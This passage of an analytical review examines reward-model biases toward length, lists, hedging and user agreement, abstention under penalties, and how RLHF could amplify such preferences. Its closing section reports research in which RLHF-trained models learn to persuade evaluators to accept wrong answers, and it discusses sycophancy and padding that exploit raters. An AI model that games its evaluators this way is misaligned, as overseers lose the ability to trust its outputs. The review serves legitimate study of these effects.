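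*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one right and one wrong solution per problem. The right solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model then rewrote each right solution to be much more verbose while keeping its answer, which raised the average to 477 words. The reward models scored the wrong solution against each version of the right one. If length made no difference, a reward model would prefer the right solution equally often in both comparisons.

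| Reward model | Prefers concise right answer to wrong one | Prefers verbose right answer to wrong one | Gap (points) | Gap after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | −5.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | −6.4 |

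DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, shows a clear bias toward length. It did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but chose correctly 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was longer. A test in which correct answers happened to be longer would therefore have made it seem competent at judging mathematics.

The four newer reward models instead penalised the longer rewrites. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbose answers, and the researchers think this overcorrected, so the models now sometimes prefer a concise wrong answer to a verbose right one. That is a reasonable explanation, but part of the penalty may have been deserved, because the rewriting could have made some solutions worse. A small model that makes mistakes on these problems had to stretch correct solutions to almost three times their length, and it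 may have introduced errors or confusing steps. The paper describes checking the original solutions but not the rewritten ones.

The experiment also omits the most important comparison for visible diligence, a long wrong answer against a short right one, like the elaborate 79 against the plain 80. The researchers lengthened only the right answers. DeBERTa would likely score the long wrong answer higher, while the newer models would probably score it lower, at least in mathematics.

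The newer models penalise length here, whereas the reward models tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues favoured it. Those earlier models were trained on different data and tested on everyday questions with no single right answer. Because both the models and the task differ, we can't tell whether developers have largely fixed the bias or whether reward models penalise padding only in mathematics.

The newer models also show how misleading a correlation like the one from 2023 can be. On RewardBench2, a broader test with many kinds of prompt, their scores still rose with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. But all four had given the verbose maths solutions lower scores, so the correlations can't come from a simple rule that more words earn more points.

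### Which biases a simple correction removes

The last column of the table comes from a correction that needs no retraining. In each reward model's final layer, the researchers found a direction p for verbosity much as Cahyono and Subramanian found one for stakes, by subtracting the average activations for concise right answers from the average for verbose ones. They scaled p to length 1 and removed that component from the activations h for any new answer:

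h′ = h − (p · h) p

Here p · h measures how far the activations point in the verbose direction, and the reward model computes its score from h′ instead of h. If the model represents length mainly along one direction, its score should stop depending on length.

This reduced the gap for all five reward models, although for Skywork-Llama-8B the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to about 46% on both comparisons, which confirms that its apparent skill came from relying on length. Mean accuracy on RewardBench2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

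The same technique reduced the bias against answers that express uncertainty and, for only some of the models, the bias towards options in a particular position in a list. It failed to correct the bias towards agreeing with the user. Even when a reward model could pick the right answer unaided, a user's wrong suggestion led it to prefer that suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. Removing the direction for agreement tended to reduce agreement with correct suggestions as well. The researchers also found that scores correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models, and they argue that removing a single direction could not correct this.

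Length is among the easier biases to correct once someone has built response pairs that expose it. A developer could plausibly remove most of the reward for padding and still leave the policy with other incentives to please the user.

### When extra length is worth having

There is a good case for keeping some of the preference for length. Someone who asks how to move a website to a new host needs every step, and a short answer that skips the backup is worse. On questions like that, length and quality go together because a complete answer takes more space. A reward model that ignored length completely might lose a useful clue to quality, and one that penalised it would train the policy to leave things out.

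*One Bias After Another* cites two papers from 2025 to support this view. Hu and colleagues argue that the preference for length is more than a spurious correlation and has to be broken down into how desirable an answer is and how much information it carries. Bu and colleagues observe that existing methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and hurt performance. The maths results may be an example. When the right answer was verbose, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the wrong one in almost 44% of pairs, and a policy trained on its scores could learn to favour short wrong answers over thorough correct ones.

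The debiasing experiments only weakly support the claim that removing these preferences reduces agreement with people. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained against structure, disagreement with human raters rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, a change well within the margin of error. Removing the length direction lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's score on RewardBench2 by 1.9 points and DeBERTa's by 2.2, while the three Skywork models lost less than a point or nothing. If length were an important guide to quality in those tests, one would expect bigger losses, though the reward models may be able to find the same information elsewhere in the answer.

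Useful information can't easily explain the reward models' preference for padding either. GPT-4o was told to add only length, and although it surely added some content too, people preferred the shorter version about two times in three, while the reward models preferred the longer one three times in five. If the added content had been useful, the people reading the same text would have benefited from it as well.

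Lists are a different case because people may prefer them for being easier to scan. If so, a reward model that scores them higher has learned something true about its users. Premise 2 doesn't depend on the preference being mistaken, since training pushes a policy towards headings and numbered steps either way. The argument that length and layout help readers bears mostly on whether users end up worse off.

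Researchers exaggerated these features on purpose, so it is less clear how much the preferences matter in practice. In a more natural test, *One Bias After Another* had each reward model choose among 64 answers to the same prompt. The correlation between score and length within a prompt averaged only 0.10 in absolute value on general requests and 0.08 on maths problems. Removing the length direction raised the accuracy of the chosen maths answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length therefore has a small influence on which answer is chosen from those a language model normally writes. Reinforcement learning could still increase that influence, since a policy can drift towards answers longer than any of the original 64.

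Premise 2 is therefore less well supported for length alone than is usually assumed. Careful raters dislike padding, and some recent reward models penalise it in mathematics. The evidence for structure is stronger, since people and reward models both favoured lists by a wide margin. Neither study tested sentences like "I have double-checked this result", which add almost no length and may be the easiest way to look careful. If offering a tip makes a newly trained model's answers look more diligent, these results suggest checking for extra headings and numbered steps before counting words.

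## Whether hedging is rewarded, penalised or useful

Hedging fits the hypothesis less well than length does. A longer answer looks like more work, but an answer full of doubt may look careful to one rater and ignorant to another. The word also covers several habits that raters and reward models may treat differently. Here are four cautious answers to the earlier question about the number of days from 14 March to 2 June:

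| Kind of caution | Answer |
|---|---|
| Weakened claim | I think it's 80 days. |
| Caveat | It's 80 days, but check whether your contract counts the first day. |
| Vague statement | It's somewhere between two and three months. |
| Declining to answer | I can't work that out reliably. |

Only weakened claims and caveats are hedging in the sense used so far.

### Words that weaken a claim

Early tests of reward models found a heavy penalty on phrases like "I think". In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave a public reward model questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with responses that used 30 common phrasings. Plain statements such as "The answer is" scored 4.03 on average, answers that expressed certainty ("I'm certain it's") scored 0.82, and hedged answers ("I think it's") scored −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between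 plain and hedged answers implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

Human raters were much less strict. In the preference datasets behind this reward model, weakeners appeared in 4.47% of winning texts and 5.02% of losing ones, so a text with a weakener won about 47% of the time. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in losing texts, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that raters were biased against doubt but not in favour of certainty. The small bias against doubt may be partly fair, because people and models tend to hedge when they are unsure, so hedged texts may contain more mistakes.

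The reward model seems to have turned a slight imbalance into a strong preference, as Bharadwaj and colleagues argued happens with lists and jargon. But the exact scores shouldn't be taken too seriously. The model was DeBERTa, which later did no better than chance on maths solutions of similar length, and a short phrase about a capital city is unlike the full answers in most preference data.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how reward models score answers that state confidence as a number. They took answers from RewardBench, added a prompt requesting a confidence score, and attached random scores. When two copies of an answer differed only in that score, the reward models consistently favoured the one with high confidence (7 to 10) over the one with low confidence (0 to 3), whether the answer had won or lost its original comparison.

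Reinforcement learning with ordinary reward models generally raised the accuracy of two small language models but worsened their calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Leng and colleagues also retrained a reward model to favour high confidence on winning answers and low confidence on losing ones. Using this reward model lowered one language model's calibration error on GSM8K by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

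These reward models are old now, but newer ones also penalise expressed doubt. In 2026, *One Bias After Another* found that DeBERTa and four newer reward models all scored a wrong answer higher without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" than with it. Hedging the right answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average.

A reward model can reasonably score a plain right answer above a hedged right one, since needless doubt doesn't help the reader. Scoring a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one is much harder to defend. After the researchers removed the direction for uncertainty from each reward model, the model favoured plain wording on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly and hedged wording where it hadn't. The reward models apparently contain some information about when doubt is appropriate, which the general penalty on hedging had hidden.

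### Confident errors and refusals

Raters who can't easily check an answer may also judge it by its tone. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to be authoritative, or to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Crowdworkers marked the errors they saw, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

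The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also thought the uncertain answers contained more factual errors than answers written without instructions about tone, but the researchers found that they contained fewer. The uncertain answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Ratings of overall quality rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). That correlation can't show whether raters liked the confident tone or better answers sounded more confident. The cautious instruction was also extreme. It told the model to write as if unfamiliar with the topic, so raters might mind an occasional "I think" much less.

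Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each of ten kinds of error lowered a response's overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, well ahead of factual errors. Refusals are also easier to spot, and agreement between annotators was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so a prompt that asks for caution can push a model towards the response that raters mark down most.

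### Vague statements and caveats

The reward models tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues penalised "I think" but favoured vagueness. Weakeners such as "I think" come from a handful of common phrases, which a reward model can easily learn to detect. A vague sentence contains no such phrase and may pass for broad coverage of the topic. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may also attract fewer penalties in the training data because they are harder to prove wrong.

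A caveat may or may not be useful to the user. "Check whether your contract counts the first day" adds something the user may need to know, without expressing doubt about the calculation. "This answer may contain errors, so please consult a professional" adds little but length. The reward-model tests described here didn't distinguish between these two kinds of caveat. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes a similar gap in earlier research on hedging, which did not distinguish performed hesitancy from genuine signs of uncertainty.

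If reward models do favour vagueness and caveats but penalise phrases that weaken a claim, such as "I think", a policy trained on their scores should respond to a threat with vaguer claims and more warnings, but no more of these weakening phrases. A researcher who counted all cautious wording together could miss this, because a rise in warnings might cancel out a fall in weakening phrases.

Even if reward models penalise weakened claims in general, the size of the penalty could still depend on the stakes. For example, "I think it's 80 days" might score 3 points below "It's 80 days" on the bare question, but only 1 point below when the user says a career depends on the answer. The hedged answer would lose both times, but the stakes interaction would be +2, and the predicted share of raters who choose it would rise from 5% to 27%. None of these reward-model tests varied the stakes in the prompt.

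### When caution pays

Whether a model should admit doubt or decline to answer depends partly on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining earns 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c

This is greater than 0, the score for declining, only if

p > c / (1 + c)

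If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains (c = 1), the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. For c = 9, the threshold is 90%. If a wrong answer loses no points (c = 0), as on a test that only counts right answers, the model should always answer.

If a right answer earns g points, a wrong one loses c and declining scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above c/(g + c). A tip for a right answer raises g, so a model that maximised its expected payment would answer more often, at lower confidence. A fine for a wrong answer raises c, so the same model would decline more often. "My career depends on this" could raise both, since a good answer might bring a promotion and a bad one a dismissal. If both doubled, the threshold would not change.

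Tips and threats should therefore have opposite effects on caution. If both make a model more cautious, it is probably responding to a general cue that the task is important, since weighing gains against losses would not increase caution in both cases.

Unlike declining to answer, expressing doubt lets the user decide whether to rely on the answer. Someone who reads "I'm about 80% sure" can use the answer when a mistake would do little harm and look it up when a mistake would do a lot. That figure should change only if the model does something that makes the answer more or less likely to be right, such as checking it again, and not just because the user says the answer matters to their career.

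*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule in which a right answer earns 1 − τ and a wrong one loses τ, so τ is the confidence threshold for answering. The paper points out that this gives the model an incentive to abstain below the threshold but doesn't ensure that it can estimate its chance of being right.

### Stating a penalty or a threshold

Telling a model the penalty for a mistake seems to do little on its own. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) put the scoring rule in the prompt and raised the penalty to as much as 100 points, at which answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. It tested ten models from 2025 on questions from GSM8K, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). The models could either reply "ABSTAIN" or give an answer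 and state their confidence in it.

The models answered almost every question, however high the penalty for a wrong answer. Their stated confidence rightly changed little with the penalty, but they didn't act on it. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano's average confidence was 51% at penalties of 10 points or more. At those penalties, the confidence threshold for answering is at least 91%, so the model should usually have declined. Its average score was −0.69, on a scale where a wrong answer scores between −0.91 and −0.99. If it had declined whenever its confidence was below the threshold, its average would have been almost exactly 0.

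Some models' stated confidence poorly predicted whether their answers were correct. GPT-4.1-mini was 91% confident on average in the same test but got most of the questions wrong. If it had answered or declined according to its stated confidence, its average score would have risen from −0.85 to −0.17, which is still worse than declining every question.

The prompt's instruction to "Provide your best answer" may have discouraged abstention. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to abstain if confidence was too low, but the results hardly changed.

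*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers and a fifth option to ask an all-knowing adviser. The prompt told the model to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be right, then to answer if the estimate was above a stated threshold and choose the adviser if it was below. As the researchers raised the threshold, GPT-4o chose the adviser more often, and the answers it did give were more often right.

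They also altered confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model, by adding a direction to its activations, much as Cahyono and Subramanian did for stakes. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when steered towards high confidence. This is good evidence that something like confidence affects whether the model answers.

The two studies are compatible, and much of the difference probably comes from the instructions. Kumaran and colleagues gave the models a percentage threshold and a procedure for using it, while Wang and colleagues gave them a penalty from which they would have had to derive the threshold themselves. Even the version of Wang and colleagues' prompt that told the models to use their confidence left out the threshold. Declining may also have been more likely in Kumaran and colleagues' study because they offered help from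 an adviser, while abstaining in the other study earned nothing.

The results also depended on the prompt and the model. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it had declined only 4% of questions in an earlier phase. The results therefore show what some models can do with a suitable prompt.

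The studies also used different standards for success. Kumaran and colleagues checked whether abstention varied with the threshold, while Wang and colleagues compared each decision with the best one available. GPT-4o would also have done badly by that stricter standard, because when it was 80% confident, it was as likely to decline as to answer at a stated threshold of only about 46%.

One prompt in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) states both the penalty and the threshold, telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because a mistake loses 3 points. If a model abstained sensibly with that prompt but not with the penalty alone, it would be failing to work out the threshold from the penalty. If it failed with both, it would be failing to estimate its confidence or to act on it.

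An ordinary incentive prompt such as "My career depends on this" gives a model less guidance than either study did, because it contains no figures and no permission to decline. If a stated penalty of 100 points hardly affects abstention, a vague threat is unlikely to produce well-judged abstention, although it could still make the wording more cautious. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses a much stronger prompt, in which the user will be "imprisoned and fined" if the model makes mistakes. But that prompt also includes an instruction to say "I Don't Know" unless the model is "super confident", so any increase in abstention could come from the instruction rather than the threat.

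### Where the doubt has to fall

A model that declines more questions hasn't necessarily become a better judge of its own answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) notes that declining removes an error only when the answer would otherwise have been wrong. Kumaran and colleagues report results that can be used to check this for GPT-4o. The model first had to answer every question. It then saw the same questions with an option to decline and a prompt that urged it to be very careful because "It's better to be safe than sorry". The last three columns below show its score per 100 questions, calculated from those results, under different penalties for a mistake.

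| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 2 | Score, c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer | 63.7% | 36.3% | 0% | 27.4 | −8.9 | −263.0 |
| Could decline | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 16.6 | 3.2 | −90.6 |
| Declining everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The careful version gave 229 fewer wrong answers and 337 fewer right ones per 1,000 questions. Declining the same number of questions at random would have left 27.6% right and 15.8% wrong, so GPT-4o was only a little better than chance at choosing which answers to withhold. Its caution is better than both answering everything and declining everything only if a wrong answer is penalised between about 1.5 and 2.2 times as much as a right answer is rewarded. The result was partly because the prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option.

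GPT-4o's decisions depended on its confidence. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered its chance of declining to answer by about 12 points. But confidence can affect a model's behaviour without reliably indicating which answers are wrong. In Gemma, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 62% of the time.

Doubt expressed in words can be informative. Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models to express certainty or doubt when answering multiple-choice questions. Hedged answers were right 32% of the time and confident answers 53%. A reader who trusted the confident answers more would therefore have done better than one who ignored the wording, even though nearly half of the confident answers were wrong.

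The same researchers tested how much such wording helps people. Participants saw hard questions about capital cities, each with an answer from an AI called Marvin, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up earned nothing. When Marvin hedged only its wrong answers, participants made the best choice 97% of the time.

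In another version, Marvin hedged five right answers during the first 20 questions. Participants made the best choice only 66% of the time in the miscalibrated rounds, but 98% once Marvin's hedging was well calibrated. Confident wrong answers harmed participants' choices for longer. Participants made the best choice in 76% of those miscalibrated rounds, and in only 86% of rounds after Marvin's wording had become reliable.

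In a separate test, people relied on plain, unhedged statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements with phrases like "I'm certain". A reward model that favours plain wording for right and wrong answers alike therefore favours wording that people tend to trust.

Hedging under stakes shows better judgement only if it falls on the answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and a threat raises the number of hedged answers from 10 to 40. If the original 10 hedges covered 6 wrong answers, 14 wrong answers remain among the 90 unhedged ones. Thirty new hedges placed at random would cover about 5 of those 14, and the other 25 would fall on right answers. Hedges placed with better judgement might cover 12 of the 14. The total would be 40 hedges in both cases, so a researcher has to mark the answers as well as count the hedges.

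## How training could turn a preference into a response to stakes

A preference for long answers to every prompt doesn't by itself explain an incentive effect. Suppose a model writes 200 words on average in reply to a plain request and 220 when the user adds that a career depends on the answer. If training adds 70 words to both averages, they become 270 and 290, and the incentive effect is still 20 words. The hypothesis can explain a larger effect only if it includes a reason why training would lengthen answers to the second prompt more than answers to the first.

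There are at least three routes by which it could:

- (a) The reward model credits diligence more when the prompt mentions stakes.
- (b) The reward model credits diligence equally on every prompt, but the reference model's answers vary more when the prompt mentions stakes, so training has more long answers to favour.
- (c) The policy learns from other prompts that serious language goes with close scrutiny, and responds to a tip or threat in the same way.

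More than one of these could be true at once. How each would work depends on what training is aiming for.

### The target of training

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the balance between a high score and closeness to the reference model as a quantity to maximise. For each prompt, it is the average of r(x, y) minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that achieves the maximum has a known form:

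π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, π\*(y|x) is the same probability for the best possible policy, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Each answer's new probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then rescaled so that the total is 1. A smaller β makes the factors more extreme. An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however well it would score.

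*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) compares training with a KL penalty to updating a belief, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring answer.

The formula multiplies the odds of one answer to a prompt against another by exp(score difference/β). If a mention of stakes raises every answer's score equally, the score differences stay the same, and so does the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues show that this holds for any amount added to the scores that depends only on the prompt.

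The formula also covers models trained without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced a method that adjusts the policy directly on preference data. It has the same target, with the reward implicit in the policy. Korbak and colleagues point out that real training only approximates this target, and that a language model may not be able to represent it exactly.

### Route (a): a larger reward under stakes

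In the earlier invented example, the elaborate answer about the dates scored 0.5 points higher than the plain one on the bare question and 1.5 points higher when a career depended on it. Suppose the reference model gives the elaborate answer 30% of the time in both cases, and β is 0.5. The best policy then gives it 54% of the time on the bare question and 90% of the time under stakes. Training has created an incentive effect of 36 percentage points that was absent from the reference model.

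The size of the effect depends on the stakes interaction divided by β, so a tiny interaction could matter if the penalty is weak. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a β of 0.04 in its standard runs. At that value, a stakes interaction of 0.04 points would multiply the odds of the elaborate answer by 2.7. Among human raters, the same interaction would raise the chance of choosing the elaborate answer over an evenly matched one from 50% to 51%. An experimenter would need about 39,000 comparisons with each kind of prompt to detect that change reliably. Training may stop well short of the ideal policy, so the real effect on the model would probably be smaller. Even so, a survey of a few hundred raters could easily miss the interaction that caused it.

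The closest evidence for this route is about agreement with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

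The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased agreement on prompts where the reward favoured it and reduced agreement on the others. A reward that depends on the prompt can therefore push behaviour in opposite directions on different prompts, as route (a) requires.

Those scores compare answers to the same prompt, which includes the user's mistaken belief, so they don't show how much that belief affected the preference. A reward model that doesn't know the right answer might prefer the wrong one even without it. *One Bias After Another* fills part of this gap by showing that a user's wrong suggestion changed which answer the reward models preferred. The idea that a remark about stakes would similarly change their preference for diligence is an inference.

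It is also unclear where a reward model would learn to score diligence differently when a prompt mentions stakes. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, only pairs with one agreeing answer and one correcting answer can move the average scores of the two groups apart. By the same reasoning, preference data can teach a response to stakes directly only through pairs that differ in diligence, on prompts that mention stakes. If few raters type "my career depends on this", the reward model would have to generalize from other serious prompts.

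Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, because that person may share the prompt's mistake. The effect of stakes on ratings could instead be weakest in that case. A paid rater who invents a threatened career knows that no career is at risk, and may judge the answers no more strictly than usual. Someone else who reads the same prompt might believe the threat is real.

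### Route (b): the same reward, but more varied answers

A uniform preference can also widen the gap between two prompts. In an invented example, answer lengths follow a normal distribution, and each extra word adds λ = 0.02 to the reward divided by β. If one answer is 50 words longer than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the shorter one by e, or about 2.7.

If L is the length, μ the average and σ the standard deviation, the reference model's probabilities are proportional to exp(−(L − μ)²/2σ²). Multiplying by exp(λL) and completing the square gives another bell curve with the same standard deviation and a new average:

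μ_new = μ + λσ²

The average therefore moves by λ times the variance. The table shows this shift for a neutral prompt and for four versions of the prompt with stakes, which differ only in how much the reference model's answers vary.

| Prompt | Average before | Standard deviation | Words added by training | Average after | Gap from neutral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 200 | 60 | 72 | 272 | |
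| Stakes, much more varied | 220 | 80 | 128 | 348 | 76 |
| Stakes, spread grows with the average | 220 | 66 | 87 | 307 | 35 |
| Stakes, equally varied | 220 | 60 | 72 | 292 | 20 |
| Stakes, less varied | 220 | 50 | 50 | 270 | −2 |

If answer lengths on the incentive prompt have a standard deviation of 80 words, training increases the incentive effect from 20 words to 76, even though the reward model gives the same reward per word on both prompts. If the variances are equal, the effect stays at 20 words. If stakes make answer lengths more uniform, the same preference can eliminate the effect.

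An increase in spread from 60 to 80 words is a generous assumption. Suppose instead that a tip adds 40 words to half of the answers and nothing to the rest. The average still rises by 20 words, but the spread barely changes, and training would widen the gap only to about 28 words. Route (b) has a large effect only if stakes make some answers far longer than others.

The direction also depends on the reward model. Some newer ones penalise length on maths problems. If each extra word lowered the reward by 0.02, the averages in the first comparison would fall to 128 words for the neutral prompt and 92 for the prompt with stakes, so a user who offered a tip would get a shorter answer.

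Shapira and colleagues prove that, even without assuming a bell curve, training shifts the average of any feature in proportion to the feature's covariance with exp(r/β) among the reference model's answers. When training pressure is weak, the shift is roughly the covariance with the reward itself, divided by β. If the reward is for length, average length again shifts by about λ times the variance. Training can also shift features that don't affect the reward. For example, if the reference model's longer answers tend to contain more caveats, rewarding length will lead to more caveats even if the reward model doesn't reward them.

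For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers with the feature. Training therefore changes the share little when it is near 0 or 100%. Suppose the reference model claims to have double-checked in 5% of answers to a neutral prompt and 20% of answers to a prompt that mentions stakes, and the reward triples the odds of such a claim under both prompts. The shares become 14% and 43%, and the gap grows from 15 points to 29. If the shares started at 80% and 95%, the same reward would shrink the gap from 15 points to 6.

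Comparing the probabilities of fixed answers before and after training could distinguish route (a) from route (b), but comparing average lengths can't. Under route (b), the added words change the odds between any two given answers by the same factor in the policy as in the reference model, even if average length changes a lot. Under route (a), the stakes interaction multiplies that factor by exp(interaction/β).

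More varied answers may matter even if training stops early. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) derives a limit on how fast a policy can change on a given prompt. When the answers barely differ in reward, the gradient used to update the policy almost vanishes. If stakes made the answers vary more in length, and the reward depended on length, the policy could learn faster on those prompts.

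The arithmetic of route (b) is correct, but it relies on an assumed spread of response lengths in the reference model. The published accounts of the PyTorch test give average lengths without their spread, and they describe a finished chatbot, not the reference model. If lengths followed a bell curve and the reward rose linearly with length, training would leave the spread unchanged and the finished model's spread could be used instead, but neither condition is likely to hold exactly.

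Under route (b), imitation of human writing also explains part of the effect. In the illustration, 20 words of the gap and the difference in spread exist before reinforcement learning begins. The reward model's bias accounts for the other 56 words.

### How far training amplifies a slight preference

Routes (a) and (b) both work only if training turns small differences in reward into visible differences in behaviour. Singhal and colleagues measured this directly for length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models, small by current standards, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Their preference data came from people rating answers to open questions (WebGPT), from upvotes on a technical forum (Stack), and from automatically generated dialogues (RLCD).

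| Data | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 63% | 64% |

Language-model judges determined the win rates by comparing each trained model's answers with the same model's answers before reinforcement learning. In WebGPT, the longer answer won only slightly more than half of the pairs, yet training more than doubled the average answer length.

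To see how much of the improvement in reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared scores within each band. In the standard runs, 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is not very reliable, because answers before and after training differed so much in length that few bands contained many of both. In a run with a stronger penalty, where the lengths overlapped more, 15% of the gain remained. The method also counts anything useful that comes with extra length, such as another relevant fact, as part of the effect of length.

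More strikingly, a reward based only on length worked about as well as ordinary RLHF. The researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest score to answers of a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The policy got no credit for being right, relevant or clear. When judges compared each policy's answers with the original model's, they preferred this policy's about as often as they preferred those from ordinary RLHF.

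The judges' bias toward long answers, which Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, may explain part of the result, but length alone doesn't explain all of it. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model gave an average length of 141 tokens and a 48% win rate. The policy trained for length won 56% of the time with an average of only 118 tokens. The researchers suspect that the penalty for diverging from the reference model discouraged repetition, so the policy had to write more descriptive answers. If so, rewarding one sign of effort can also make answers somewhat more substantive, though the judges' preferences can't show whether the answers were correct more often.

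Real training followed the formula only loosely in these experiments. In the bell-curve example, tripling β should cut the added length to a third. When Singhal and colleagues tripled β from 0.04 to 0.12, the added length on WebGPT fell from 130 tokens to 20, a larger drop than the formula predicts. On Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit, it fell only from 54 to 47, and on RLCD it rose slightly, from 35 to 38. The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size, so the 76 words in the illustration are not a forecast.

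Balancing the data didn't reliably remove the preference either. The researchers removed pairs until longer answers had no advantage. On WebGPT, this eliminated the reward model's correlation with length, but the model then predicted the raters' choices barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The best result was on Stack, where a policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the original model, and the judges preferred them to those from standard training 57% of the time.

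Correcting for length may also change which signs of care a policy shows. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a newer reward model, with and without a per-token penalty. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so reinforcement learning doesn't amplify every feature.

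Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. A simpler possibility is that short answers leave less room for caveats and shown working, which would make them sound more confident and be less accurate even if training didn't reward confidence. In either case, a developer who has corrected for length can't assume that the other signs of diligence have stayed the same. For example, offering a tip might now lead the model to add an assurance instead of an extra paragraph.

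None of these experiments compared prompts with and without stakes. They show that training can amplify a preference, which is part of premise 4, but not that it amplifies the incentive effect.

### Approval without correctness

Training can also make answers more convincing without making them more correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers from models before and after RLHF. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The evaluators weren't told which model produced each output, and they earned more for correct judgements.

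| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
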